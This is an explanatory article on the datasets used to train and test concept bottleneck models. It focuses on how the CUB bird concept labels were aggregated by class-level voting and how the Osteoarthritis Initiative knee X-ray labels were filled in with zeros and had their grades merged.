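# Benchmark datasets for concept bottleneck models and the artifacts in their labels

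## What a concept bottleneck model is and what its datasets must supply

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of named properties, called concepts, such as "black wing" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in an x-ray of a knee. It then computes its final answer from those estimates alone. An ordinary neural network predicts the species or disease grade directly from the pixels, so a birdwatcher or radiologist has no concept estimates to check or correct.

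Groups working on face recognition and animal identification used versions of this design in 2009, before it had its current name, but networks trained end to end soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern image networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it the form that most later variants share. To train or test such a model, researchers need examples labeled with both concepts and a final answer. Few datasets have both, so most published results come from a handful of them, and how people labeled that handful affects almost every number in the field.

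### From a photograph to a species

For a photograph $x$ of a crow, a suitable dataset supplies a final label $y$, "crow", and a list $c$ of $k$ concept labels, each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For example, "black wing" is 1 and "red belly" is 0. The model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the photograph into $k$ estimates, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns those estimates into a species, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The full prediction is $f(g(x))$. The estimates $\hat{c}$ are the bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about the photograph.

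Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by taking an existing network, resizing one of its layers to exactly $k$ units, and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards the label of one concept. In their bird model, $f$ is a single linear layer, so the score for "crow" is a weighted sum of the concept scores. The model needs concept labels only for training, and at test time it receives only the photograph.

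### What researchers measure

Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs for which the model's prediction matches the dataset's label. If a model gets 109 of 112 concepts right for a photograph of a crow, its concept accuracy on that photograph is about 97%, roughly the average that Koh and colleagues reported for birds. High concept accuracy is supposed to show that the unit named "black wing" tracks black wings, so that a person can take its output at face value. Koh and colleagues treat it as a precondition for correcting the model by hand, though they note in a footnote that a model relying on accidental correlations can also score well if the validation images share those correlations. They also count about nine absent labels for every present one on average, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would score about 90%.

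Task accuracy is the share of inputs whose final label the model predicts correctly. Researchers usually compare it with the accuracy of a similar network trained without concepts, to see how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. On birds, the standard network of Koh and colleagues named the right species for 82.5% of test photographs, and their best bottleneck model did so for 80.1%. Knee grades are ordered, so for those they measured the typical size of the error (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 3), which was slightly lower for the bottleneck model (0.418) than for the standard network (0.441).

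An intervention replaces some of the predicted concept values with the dataset's labels at test time and recomputes the final prediction. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) give the example of a black bird with a black beak. If its size changes from "medium" to "large" and every other concept stays the same, the model may switch its prediction from crow to raven. So if the concept predictor overestimates the size of a crow in a photograph and the model answers "raven", a user who can judge the bird's size but doesn't know the species can correct that one concept, and $f$ then returns "crow".

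Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, write the benefit as a difference between two accuracies. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\Delta = \Pr[f(t(\hat{c})) = y] - \Pr[f(\hat{c}) = y],$$

where $t$ overwrites a limited number of entries of $\hat{c}$ with corrected values. A large $\Delta$ is supposed to show that people and the model can work together, and that the final answer depends on the concepts in the way the design promises. In the knee experiment of Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

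Experimenters usually correct related concepts in a single step and call the set a concept group. For example, they correct all the wing-colour concepts together, because a person who looks at a wing reports its colour once. The "expert" in the standard experiment is a program that looks up the dataset's own concept labels. Concept accuracy and intervention gains are both calculated as if the labels $c$ were correct, so errors in $c$ affect both.

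An intervention also changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee, which may predict the arthritis grade well without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

### Training schemes and concept embeddings

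The two parts of a CBM can be trained separately or together, and the choice affects how well interventions work. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concept labels from photographs, while $f$ learns to predict species from the true concept labels. At test time $f$ receives the estimates of $g$, which it was not trained on, but it works well when someone replaces them with true labels.

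Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make. Accuracy on birds was nearly the same, at 76.0% for independent and 75.7% for sequential training.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the sum, over all training examples, of

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j),$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong species, $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts. With a small $\lambda$ the concept units can drift towards whatever helps to predict the species. Koh and colleagues saw the consequence on the knee data: in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

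In sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives raw scores, which can take any value, instead of zeros and ones. Raw scores have no fixed value for "absent" or "present", so to correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and to the 95th for "present". Graded scores can also carry information about the species beyond what the concept's name suggests, which is called leakage.

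The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, gives each concept more room. For concept $i$ it computes two vectors from the photograph, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent", together with a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-.$$

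An intervention sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training intervenes on each concept with 25% probability so that $f$ learns to respond to interventions. In the bird experiments each vector has 16 entries, so $f$ receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts, compared with 112 in a plain CBM. The extra capacity is meant for concept-incomplete datasets, in which the concepts are not enough to determine the final label.

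### Labels for a photograph, labels for a species

A dataset can label concepts per image or per class. A per-image label, which many papers call "instance-level", records what an annotator judged to be true of one image. A class-level label records what holds for the class as a whole and is copied to every image in that class.

Image-level and class-level labels can differ. For a crow photographed head-on with its wings out of view, an annotator looking at the picture can mark the wing colour as not visible, but the class-level label still marks "black wing" as present because crows have black wings. Class-level labels make $c$ a function of $y$, so a dataset of 200 species contains at most 200 different concept lists, however many photographs it holds. They also erase differences within a species, such as those between males and females or between young birds and adults.

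Whether a dataset counts as concept-complete can depend on whether its concepts are labeled per class or per image. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) treats CUB, the standard bird dataset, as concept-complete because its concepts predict the species perfectly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) treats the same dataset as concept-incomplete. The first paper is referring to the class-level labels, which give each species its own list of concepts. The second is referring to the per-image labels, which can differ between two photographs of crows.

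Papers do not always distinguish class-level from instance-level concept labels. In an appendix, *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts a dataset of animals, whose images share concepts within a class, with the bird dataset, whose concepts it calls instance-level. But the same appendix adopts the processing of Koh and colleagues, which makes the bird labels class-level too. To interpret a reported concept accuracy, a reader has to find out which labels the experimenters used.

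### Why so few datasets qualify

Concept labels are expensive because a task with $m$ concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by $m$, as Skirzyński and colleagues note. Labelling the bird dataset's 11,788 photographs with its 312 candidate concepts takes about 3.7 million judgements. Class-level labels are attractive because they need far fewer. Labelling the animal dataset's 50 species with 85 attributes takes 4,250 judgements, while labelling each of its 37,322 photographs would take almost 3.2 million. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) uses a compromise for its 78,017 images and 359 attributes, in which annotators label 20 images from each class and the average of those labels describes the class.

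Few groups have paid for their own labels, so most use datasets that other people made for other purposes. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. The bird dataset Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) appears in 72 of them, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) in 22, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in 21. The knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that follows patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it, appear in only 6. However, Koh and colleagues used them alongside CUB in their experiments, and they remain the main medical example with graded concepts. None of the four datasets was designed for concept supervision. AwA2, for instance, serves research on zero-shot recognition, in which a model uses descriptions to recognise classes it has no training images for. *Recent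 Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) gives "furry" and "has claws" as examples of AwA2's attributes.

Some groups now use a language model to propose and label the concepts, which removes most of the cost. Skirzyński and colleagues object that this introduces errors whose size is hard to measure.

The table lists the dataset versions that concept bottleneck papers commonly use. The bird and knee figures come from Koh and colleagues, and the AwA2 figures come from *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced the dataset. The CelebA total comes from Skirzyński and colleagues, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built the CelebA task.

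| Dataset | Images | Final label | Concepts before and after filtering | Source of the concept labels | Labels belong to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs | 200 bird species | 312, then 112 | One crowdworker per label, not a bird expert | Images when collected; classes in the usual processed version |
| OAI | 36,369 observations (one knee of one patient at one visit) | 5 severity grades, merged into 4 | 18, then 10 | Radiologists: two readers for joint space narrowing, one for the other concepts | Images |
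| AwA2 | 37,322 photographs | 50 animal species | 85, no filtering | Attribute table carried over from the first Animals with Attributes dataset | Classes |
| CelebA | 202,599 portraits, of which the task uses about 16,900 | 256 combinations of 8 attributes | 40, then 6 | Yes/no attribute labels that come with the portraits | Images |

The number of concepts used from a dataset can differ from the number in the table. Marcou and colleagues, for example, cut CUB to 22 concepts and AwA2 to 9 to create deliberately concept-incomplete versions. The standard CUB preprocessing has changed less. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still follows Koh and colleagues in reducing the 312 concepts to 112, citing reproducibility.

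Each dataset has a main weakness. In OAI, some zeros stand for readings that no radiologist made. AwA2 does not record what individual photographs show. The CelebA task is artificial because its classes are combinations of eight attributes and the model receives concept labels for only six of them. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) also describes CelebA's concepts as insufficient for its task. In CUB, which more than half of the surveyed papers use, Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level label contradicts the annotator's judgement of the photograph for nearly one in five image-concept pairs.

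## How the CUB bird labels are made, and how often they contradict the photographs

Paid online workers labeled each image by answering multiple-choice questions about photographs of birds. Koh and colleagues later turned those answers into one fixed list of concepts per species. These class-level labels disagree with the per-image labels on nearly one pair in five.

### What the crowdworkers recorded

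Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe the collection in a technical report, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took 200 species names from an online field guide and searched Flickr for each one. Several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then checked each photograph to filter out unsuitable ones. That left 11,788 photographs, about 60 for most species.

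Workers also drew a box around each bird and clicked on 15 body parts, such as the beak, the belly and the left wing, or marked a part as out of view. Five workers clicked the parts in every photograph, and the dataset stores the median position of each part.

Workers assigned the concept labels in a separate task, using 312 yes-or-no attributes that Wah and colleagues took from a website that helps people identify birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and a worker answered one question per group. The question about belly colour, for example, offers 15 colours. Most of the questions ask about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, and a few ask about the whole bird, such as its size. Koh and colleagues note that one non-expert supplied each label. By contrast, five people located body parts such as the beak in each photograph.

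The dataset's README file, copied on GitHub as *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gives the format of the workers' answers. Each answer takes one line, which lists the photograph's number, the attribute's number, a 1 or 0 for present or absent, a certainty score from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely"), and the seconds the worker spent. Without the certainty score, a worker who saw a brown wing can't be distinguished from one who saw no wing, because both answers have a 0 for "black wing".

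The README also describes a second file, with one row per species and one column per attribute. Each entry is the percentage of the time that people judged the attribute present for that species. If workers saw black wings in 60% of the photographs of a species, the entry is 60. These labels are also class-level, but they preserve the variation among the photographs. The version that concept bottleneck papers use rounds that 60% to 1.

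Wah and colleagues warned in 2011 that part and attribute labels would contain more error and personal judgement than species labels. They hoped other groups would use the data to study how to combine answers from several workers.

### Errors in the species labels

*Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) reports that experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked all of CUB and found 494 wrong species labels. Of the mislabeled photographs, 252 show a species outside CUB's 200, and 242 show a different one of the 200. The paper gives the error rate as about 4.4%, although 494 out of 11,788 is 4.2%. When every photograph is given the concepts of its labeled species, these 494 get the concepts of a bird they don't show. With two or three such photographs among a species' 60, they can change the vote on a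 concept only where it was already close.

When experts labelled the raw Flickr results, they found that the workers' filtering had removed an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of each species, which tended to be the difficult ones. CUB therefore shows its birds more clearly than an ordinary search would. A collection that kept more difficult photographs would probably have more hidden parts and more doubtful answers.

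Van Horn and colleagues also compared Mechanical Turk workers with unpaid birdwatchers. On a quiz with 37 possible sparrow species, the combined answer of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time, and a single skilled birdwatcher did better. The workers were as accurate as the birdwatchers at clicking on body parts. The attribute questions seem to fall between these two tasks in the skill they require. It is easy to see that a wing is dark, but it takes some practice to separate buff from brown or to recognise an "all-purpose" bill.

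Label errors at this rate do little harm in training. For 40 species, Van Horn and colleagues trained one classifier on 5,257 photographs that experts had checked and another on all 6,475 raw search results, and both scored 78% on a test set that experts had verified. Errors in a test set matter more because they distort the score, and CUB's test set has them too. If about 4% of its labels are wrong, someone who identified every bird correctly would score about 96%.

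The same paper introduced NABirds, a dataset of 48,562 photographs in 555 categories. Its experts split a species into "visual categories" wherever sex, age or plumage makes its birds look different. For example, two species of hawk are split into six categories. CUB doesn't divide species this way, so a bright red male cardinal and a mostly brown female have the same label, and anyone summarising the species has to decide how to handle both.

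### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Koh and colleagues start from the per-image answers, where $a_{ij}$ is the answer about attribute $j$ in photograph $i$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Their procedure has four steps.

1. For each species $s$ and attribute $j$, compute the share $p_{sj}$ of the species' photographs in which the worker marked the attribute as present.
2. Set the voted label $v_{sj}$ to 1 if $p_{sj}$ is more than one half, and to 0 otherwise.
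3. Count the species for which $v_{sj} = 1$ and discard attribute $j$ if there are fewer than ten. This leaves 112 attributes, which become the concepts.
4. Give every photograph of species $s$ the same list, $v_{s1}, \dots, v_{s112}$.

For interventions, they also group the concepts by the beginning of their names, so that all names starting with "has_wing_color" form one group. PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models, lists the names and numbers of the 112 concepts in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, the code it uses to load CUB. In that list, all 28 groups still have at least one concept, though some have very few.

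| Property | Groups | Options offered per group | Options that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of wing, upperparts, underparts, back, breast, nape and belly; main colour | 8 | 15 | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
| Colour of forehead and crown | 2 | 15 | blue, brown, grey, yellow, black, white |
| Colour of upper tail and under tail | 2 | 15 | brown, grey, black, white, buff |
| Colour of throat | 1 | 15 | grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
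| Colour of legs and bill | 2 | 15 | grey, black, buff |
| Colour of eyes | 1 | 14 | black |
| Pattern of breast, back and tail | 3 | 4 | solid, striped, multi-coloured |
| Pattern of wing | 1 | 4 | solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured |
| Pattern of belly | 1 | 4 | solid |
| Pattern of head | 1 | 11 | eyebrow, plain |
| Bill shape | 1 | 9 | dagger, hooked (seabird), all-purpose, cone |
| Bill length | 1 | 3 | same as head, shorter than head |
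| Wing shape | 1 | 5 | rounded, pointed |
| Tail shape | 1 | 6 | notched |
| Body shape | 1 | 14 | duck-like, perching-like |
| Size | 1 | 5 | very small, small, medium |

The standard concept list has no concept for red, rufous, orange, green, olive, pink, purple or iridescent on any part of the bird, and it includes blue only for the forehead and crown. Red is missing even though the 200 species include the cardinal, the scarlet tanager and the vermilion flycatcher, whose males are mostly red. The ten-species rule favours concepts that many species share, which gives a model plenty of examples of each, but it removes features that single out a few species.

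Size loses its two largest options, "large" and "very large", so a user who judged the crow-like bird of the previous section to be large could only switch "medium" off. Tail shape, eye colour and belly pattern each keep only one option, so each becomes a yes-or-no question.

### The splits and the copies

The dataset comes with a suggested split of 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs. Koh and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, then retrain the chosen model on the training and validation photographs together. Saralajew and colleagues give the sizes as 4,796 for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,794 for testing, which is 198 photographs short of the full dataset. The validation figure is probably a slip for 1,198, since 4,796 is about four fifths of 5,994.

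Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of CUB's test photographs may also be in ImageNet, a large photo collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain image networks. Koh and colleagues pretrain their bird model on ImageNet, so its pretraining data may include some of the test photographs.

Later papers mostly reuse the finished files instead of rerunning the vote. The loader in PyTorch Concepts downloads the training, validation and test files from the code repository of the concept embedding model because, according to a comment in the code, its programmer could not find them in the repository of Koh and colleagues. The loader keeps each photograph's location, 112 concept labels and species, but not any certainty scores. Researchers who use this library therefore get the labels from the 2020 processing without any indication of which ones describe something a worker could see.

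In the original paper, Koh and colleagues write that they use the visibility information to make their intervention experiments more realistic, "but not at training time". They do not say whether a "not visible" answer counts as a vote against the concept or is left out of the vote. This can't be determined from the loader either, because it starts from labels produced after the vote.

### Ten photographs put to the vote

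An invented species shows how the vote works. Its males have black wings and its females brown, and both have white bellies and grey legs. The dataset contains ten photographs, six of males and four of females, and a different worker labels each. All ten workers label the wing color correctly. Nine call the belly white and one calls it buff. Long grass hides the legs in four photographs, and the workers labeling those answer "not visible", which the file stores as absent. Of the six who can see the legs, four say grey and two say black.

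| Concept | Workers who marked it present | Voted label | Photographs in which the worker's answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 6 of 10 | present | 4 |
| Brown wing | 4 of 10 | absent | 4 |
| White belly | 9 of 10 | present | 1 |
| Buff belly | 1 of 10 | absent | 1 |
| Grey legs, if "not visible" counts as a vote against | 4 of 10 | absent | 4 |
| Grey legs, if "not visible" drops out | 4 of 6 | present | 6 |
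| Black legs, under either rule | 2 of 10, or 2 of 6 | absent | 2 |

The vote works as intended for the belly, where one worker chose an odd word for white and the other nine outvoted that worker. For the wings, it gives the four females the male wing colour. The workers who labelled the females answered correctly, but the processed labels contradict them on two concepts for each bird. If the ten photographs had shown five males and five females, neither colour would have passed one half, and the species would have had no wing colour in the processed labels.

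The species' leg colour depends on how the rule treats hidden legs. If it counts them as votes against grey, grey gets 40% and the species has no leg colour, although most of the workers who could see the legs chose grey. If it leaves them out, grey gets 67%, and the processed labels then record grey legs even in the four photographs where grass hides the legs.

The rule also affects what kind of disagreement appears. The example has six concepts and ten photographs, which make 60 pairs. If hidden legs count as votes against a concept, the voted labels differ from the workers' answers on 16 pairs, and in 11 of those the worker saw the concept but the vote marked it absent. If hidden legs are left out of the vote, the labels differ on 18 pairs. In 7 of those the worker saw the concept but the vote marked it absent, and in the other 11 the vote marked the concept present but the worker did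 not.

### Measuring the disagreement

Saralajew and colleagues made this comparison on the real data. They kept the 112 concepts and compared each voted label with the worker's original answer. Let $\kappa_{ij}$ be the certainty score of an answer, and let $K_t$ be the set of image-concept pairs whose certainty is at least $t$. Agreement is the share of those pairs on which the two labels match:

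$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,j) \in K_t} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{ij} = v_{s(i)j}\right],$$

where $s(i)$ is the species of photograph $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they do not. Coverage is the share of all pairs that remain, $|K_t| / |K_1|$.

The labels match the workers' answers for about 82% of CUB's roughly 1.3 million image-concept pairs. That leaves roughly 240,000 contradictions, or about 20 of the 112 labels for an average photograph. Among the "definitely" answers, which cover about 55% of the pairs, agreement is about 84%.

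The small gain from filtering suggests that the contradictions don't come mainly from workers guessing. If they did, they should have been concentrated among the less certain answers, but the rounded figures imply that agreement there is about 80%, only four points below the "definitely" answers. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural, because it comes from giving a whole species one list and would remain if the workers were more confident.

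But the certainty score only records how sure workers were of their own answers. One worker may be certain that a rufous belly is red, while another, looking at a different photograph of the same species, may be just as certain that it's rufous. Filtering out uncertain answers doesn't remove confident mistakes. So the 84% figure shows that doubt explains little of the disagreement, but not how much of the rest comes from real differences between birds and how much from people confidently describing the same color differently.

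In 64 to 65% of the contradictions, the worker marked the concept as present but the voted label is "absent". In the rest, the voted label is "present" but the worker did not mark the concept. On average, voting removes about 13 concepts per photograph that the worker marked and adds about 7 that the worker did not.

### Hidden parts, plumage and mistakes

One of the three causes Saralajew and colleagues give for the contradictions is that parts of the bird are out of view, as with the wings of the crow photographed head-on. An obstacle or a low-resolution image can also hide a part. In one of the paper's examples, the class-level label includes the bird's size and leg colour, but neither can be judged from the photograph. Agreement is lowest for concepts that are hard to see, such as fine details of shape and the tail, and higher for overall colour and size. The rate of "not visible" answers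 varies across concept groups in much the same way, so the paper calls visibility a primary cause of the noise.

The certainty filter casts doubt on how much of this effect is direct. Pairs answered "not visible" have a certainty of 1, so raising the threshold to 2 removes them, yet agreement gains only about two points even at a threshold of 4. Hidden parts could also act indirectly. Workers may guess more when a part is hard to make out. If "not visible" answers count as votes against a concept, the vote can also go against a concept whose part is usually hidden, and every photograph that does show the part then disagrees with the species list.

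Some contradictions come from variation within a species, as with the wings in the invented example. The vote keeps whichever form appears in more photographs, so a female with brown wings loses the correct label "brown wing" and gains the incorrect label "black wing".

Nearly two thirds of the contradictions in the audit are concepts that the vote removed, and two plumages alone would not obviously produce such a lopsided result. It could arise if workers' answers were so spread out that no option won a majority. Suppose ten workers each label a different photograph of one species, and four call the back brown, three call it buff and three call it grey. No colour passes one half, so the vote removes the recorded back colour from all ten photographs. The audit does not test this explanation, but it would fit a vocabulary with 15 colour words for each part and workers with no training in using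 them.

The workers also make mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked concepts for its body and tail. The class-level label may well describe the bird more accurately than this incorrect per-image label, but it matches the photograph no better.

The audit includes examples and comparisons between concept groups, but it does not measure how much each cause contributes. Only one worker labelled each photograph, so the answers cannot be checked against another worker's. Some of the 18% is therefore error in the per-image labels rather than the class-level ones.

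### The case for voting

Koh and colleagues combine workers' answers by vote because they consider the individual answers too noisy to use directly. Their example is the belly of a reddish bird, which some workers call red and others call rufous, a reddish brown. A model trained on the individual answers would have to predict which word a particular worker chose. They acknowledge that giving all birds of a species the same concepts is an approximation that is "mostly true for this dataset", with exceptions for parts that are out of view and differences by sex and age.

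Voting corrects random errors well. A species has about 30 training photographs. If each worker misjudged a concept one time in five, independently of the others, a vote over those 30 would be wrong only about once in 4,000 cases. For a feature that all members of a species share, the voted label should therefore be much more reliable than any single answer.

Voting works less well for errors that workers share. Van Horn and colleagues found that adding more untrained workers did not bring the answer to the sparrow quiz close to the truth, because people who confuse two species tend to confuse them in the same way. If most workers describe a buff belly as white, the majority label will be white.

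The majority vote treats each colour separately instead of picking the most common one. If 45% of the answers for a species' belly are red and 40% are rufous, neither reaches a majority, and the species is labelled as having a belly that is neither red nor rufous. Neither colour is among the 112 concepts in the finished dataset, but the published list doesn't show whether this is because the answers were split or because too few species are red.

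Results from trained models give voting some support. In an appendix, Saralajew and colleagues train models on one kind of label and score them on the other. A plain concept bottleneck model matches the per-image answers on 81.1% of pairs when trained on class-level labels, and on 80.0% when trained on the per-image answers themselves. The class-level labels were therefore no worse for training, even with the workers' own answers as the standard. The model trained on per-image answers also agrees more with the class-level labels (84.1%) than with the per-image answers, as one would expect if per-image labels are typical features of the species plus a good deal of noise. The evidence is modest, though, because most labels are "absent" under either method and a model can match many of them without recognising anything.

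### "Structural" and "substantially consistent"

According to the same appendix, the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent" and do not measure incompatible things. This seems to contradict the structural mismatch described in the main text, but the two claims rest on different measurements. The mismatch claim comes from comparing the labels directly, pair by pair, and finding that agreement barely improves with higher certainty. The consistency claim comes from models trained on one kind of label and tested on the other, which score about 78 to 84%, depending on the model and which labels it was trained on.

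| Model | Trained on class-level, scored on per-image | Trained on per-image, scored on class-level | Trained and scored on class-level | Trained and scored on per-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.1% | 84.1% | 94.6% | 80.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.2% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 79.8% |
| Model limited to small image patches | 80.0% | 77.7% | 90.4% | 74.8% |

The mismatch between the two sets of labels could explain the cross-label scores as well as consistency does. A model that reproduced every class-level label perfectly would match the per-image answers on about 82% of pairs, because the two sets of labels agree that often. The plain model's 81.1% is very close to that. Its score falls by more than 13 points when the per-image answers replace the class-level labels, although the photographs and the 112 concepts are the same. This drop affects how to interpret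 the concept accuracies that papers report, which they usually calculate against the class-level labels.

Both statements can hold if "consistent" means that the two sets of labels describe the same birds in broadly the same terms, which does not mean that one set can replace the other. The class-level list is probably the better source for what crows usually look like, since it pools dozens of answers. But it is wrong about a photograph wherever that photograph is not typical, and an intervention experiment that treats the list as an expert's view of the photograph gives the expert knowledge that nobody could get from the picture. Collecting a second, independent answer for a sample of the photographs would show how often two workers agree, and so how much of the 18% is the workers' noise.

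## The knee X-ray data: labels filled in and grades merged

Radiologists labeled the concepts in the knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Each x-ray keeps its own labels instead of taking those of its class, which avoids the main problem of the bird data. But the radiologists scored most features only in people who had osteoarthritis at some point in the study, and the processed dataset records unscored features as zero.

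### Patients, visits and grades

Koh and colleagues prepare the data as Emma Pierson and colleagues did in a 2019 study of knee pain. They use the first visit and the follow-ups after 12, 24, 36 and 48 months, and keep only observations with basic demographic and clinical data. This leaves 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, almost nine each, because each knee at each visit is a separate observation.

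The data are split by patient. The training set has 21,340 observations from 2,456 people, the validation set 3,709 from 421, and the test set 11,320 from 1,295. A knee changes little from one year to the next, so a random split of the x-rays would put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

The model has to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade (KLG), the standard five-step measure of how severe knee osteoarthritis looks on an x-ray. Another study of OAI patients, *The effect of interactions between BMI and sustained depressive symptoms*, defines the grades. *Automatic Detection of Knee Joints and Quantification of Knee Osteoarthritis Severity* (2017) counts the knees with each grade at the first visit. Sclerosis, in the table, is hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage.

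| KLG | What the x-ray shows | Knees at the first visit | Grade after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of osteoarthritis | 3,433 | 0 |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing of the joint space, possible bone spurs | 1,589 | 0 |
| 2 | Definite bone spurs, possible narrowing | 2,353 | 1 |
| 3 | Several moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis | 1,222 | 2 |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis | 295 | 3 |

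Given the counts in the table, a model that always predicted the average merged grade would have a root mean square error (RMSE) of about 0.84.

### Who read the x-rays

Two expert readers assigned a KLG to every x-ray. A third reader also graded the x-ray if the two disagreed about whether the knee was grade 0–1 or 2–4, or about the direction of change between visits. If the third reading matched neither of the first two, all three met and agreed on a grade. For other disagreements, the more senior reader's grade was used. These central readings took place at Boston University, according to *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*.

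Two readers also scored joint space narrowing, and a third reader was needed only when they disagreed about the direction of change. Only one reader scored each of the other features, such as bone spurs and sclerosis, so these concept labels are less reliable than the grade. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin and Saarakkala, 2019) describes agreement between readers as only moderate for both the grade and the feature scores.

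### From 18 features to ten concepts

The processing has five steps.

1. **Fill in.** The OAI scored joint space narrowing for all participants. It scored the other features only for participants who had a KLG of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Everyone else gets a zero, meaning "absent", for those features.
2. **Merge.** With the zeros in place, the concepts cannot separate most knees of grade 0 from knees of grade 1. Koh and colleagues therefore combine the two grades and move the others down by one.
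3. **Drop rare features.** They remove any feature that is absent in at least 95% of the training data, which takes the 18 features down to ten.
4. **Truncate.** Some scores, including those for narrowing, have fractions such as 1.2 or 1.6. The fraction records a change in one patient over time and does not make a 1.2 worse than another patient's 1.0, so they cut it off.
5. **Standardise.** They subtract each concept's training average and divide by its standard deviation, which puts all ten concepts on one scale.

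The ten remaining concepts are bone spurs and sclerosis at four sites each (the inner and outer sides of the thighbone and the shinbone) and joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Of the eight discarded features, four are for cysts, two for worn-down bone and two for chondrocalcinosis (calcium deposits in the cartilage). Koh and colleagues found too few positive examples to predict these features, and including them made the grade predictions worse.

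The main text of the same paper nevertheless lists "calcification" among the ten concepts, and later papers repeat it. Unless the word refers to sclerosis, it names a concept that the dataset no longer has.

### How many zeros nobody read

Eight of the ten concepts depend on the fill-in rule. Koh and colleagues do not count the X-rays it affects, but two other preparations of the OAI data allow a rough estimate.

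Tiulpin and Saarakkala removed every knee that lacked a grade or a feature score, which left 19,704 knees. Of these, 5,066 (26%) had a KLG of 0 or 1, compared with 56% at the first visit. If the removal spared every knee of grade 2 or higher, and the mix of grades stayed the same at later visits, then nearly three quarters of the low-grade knees, or about 40% of all knees, had no feature scores. The real shares could be lower, because knees get worse with time and later visits include fewer low grades. They could also be higher, if some high-grade knees lacked scores too.

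*Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024) provides similar evidence. It pairs grades with feature scores for 2,604 of the 4,796 OAI participants (54%), though it may also have excluded people for other reasons.

This many filled-in zeros could also affect which concepts the third step keeps. If 40% of a feature's values are automatic zeros and radiologists saw the feature in 8% of the x-rays they checked, it is marked present in only 4.8% of the data, and the 95% rule removes it.

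### Two patients with the same bone spur

Suppose two patients, Ada and Ben, each have a small, doubtful bone spur on the inner side of the left thighbone at their first visit. Both left knees get a KLG of 1. Four years later, Ada's left knee has worsened to grade 2. Neither of Ben's knees ever goes above grade 1.

| | Ada, first visit | Ben, first visit | Ada, four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
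| KLG | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Did a radiologist score the spur? | Yes, because Ada reaches grade 2 later | No | Yes |
| Spur score in the dataset | 1 | 0 (filled in) | 1 |
| Grade to predict, after merging | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two first-visit x-rays look alike but have different concept labels because of what happened to Ada four years later. No radiologist could have known that at the time, and a model can't infer it from the image.

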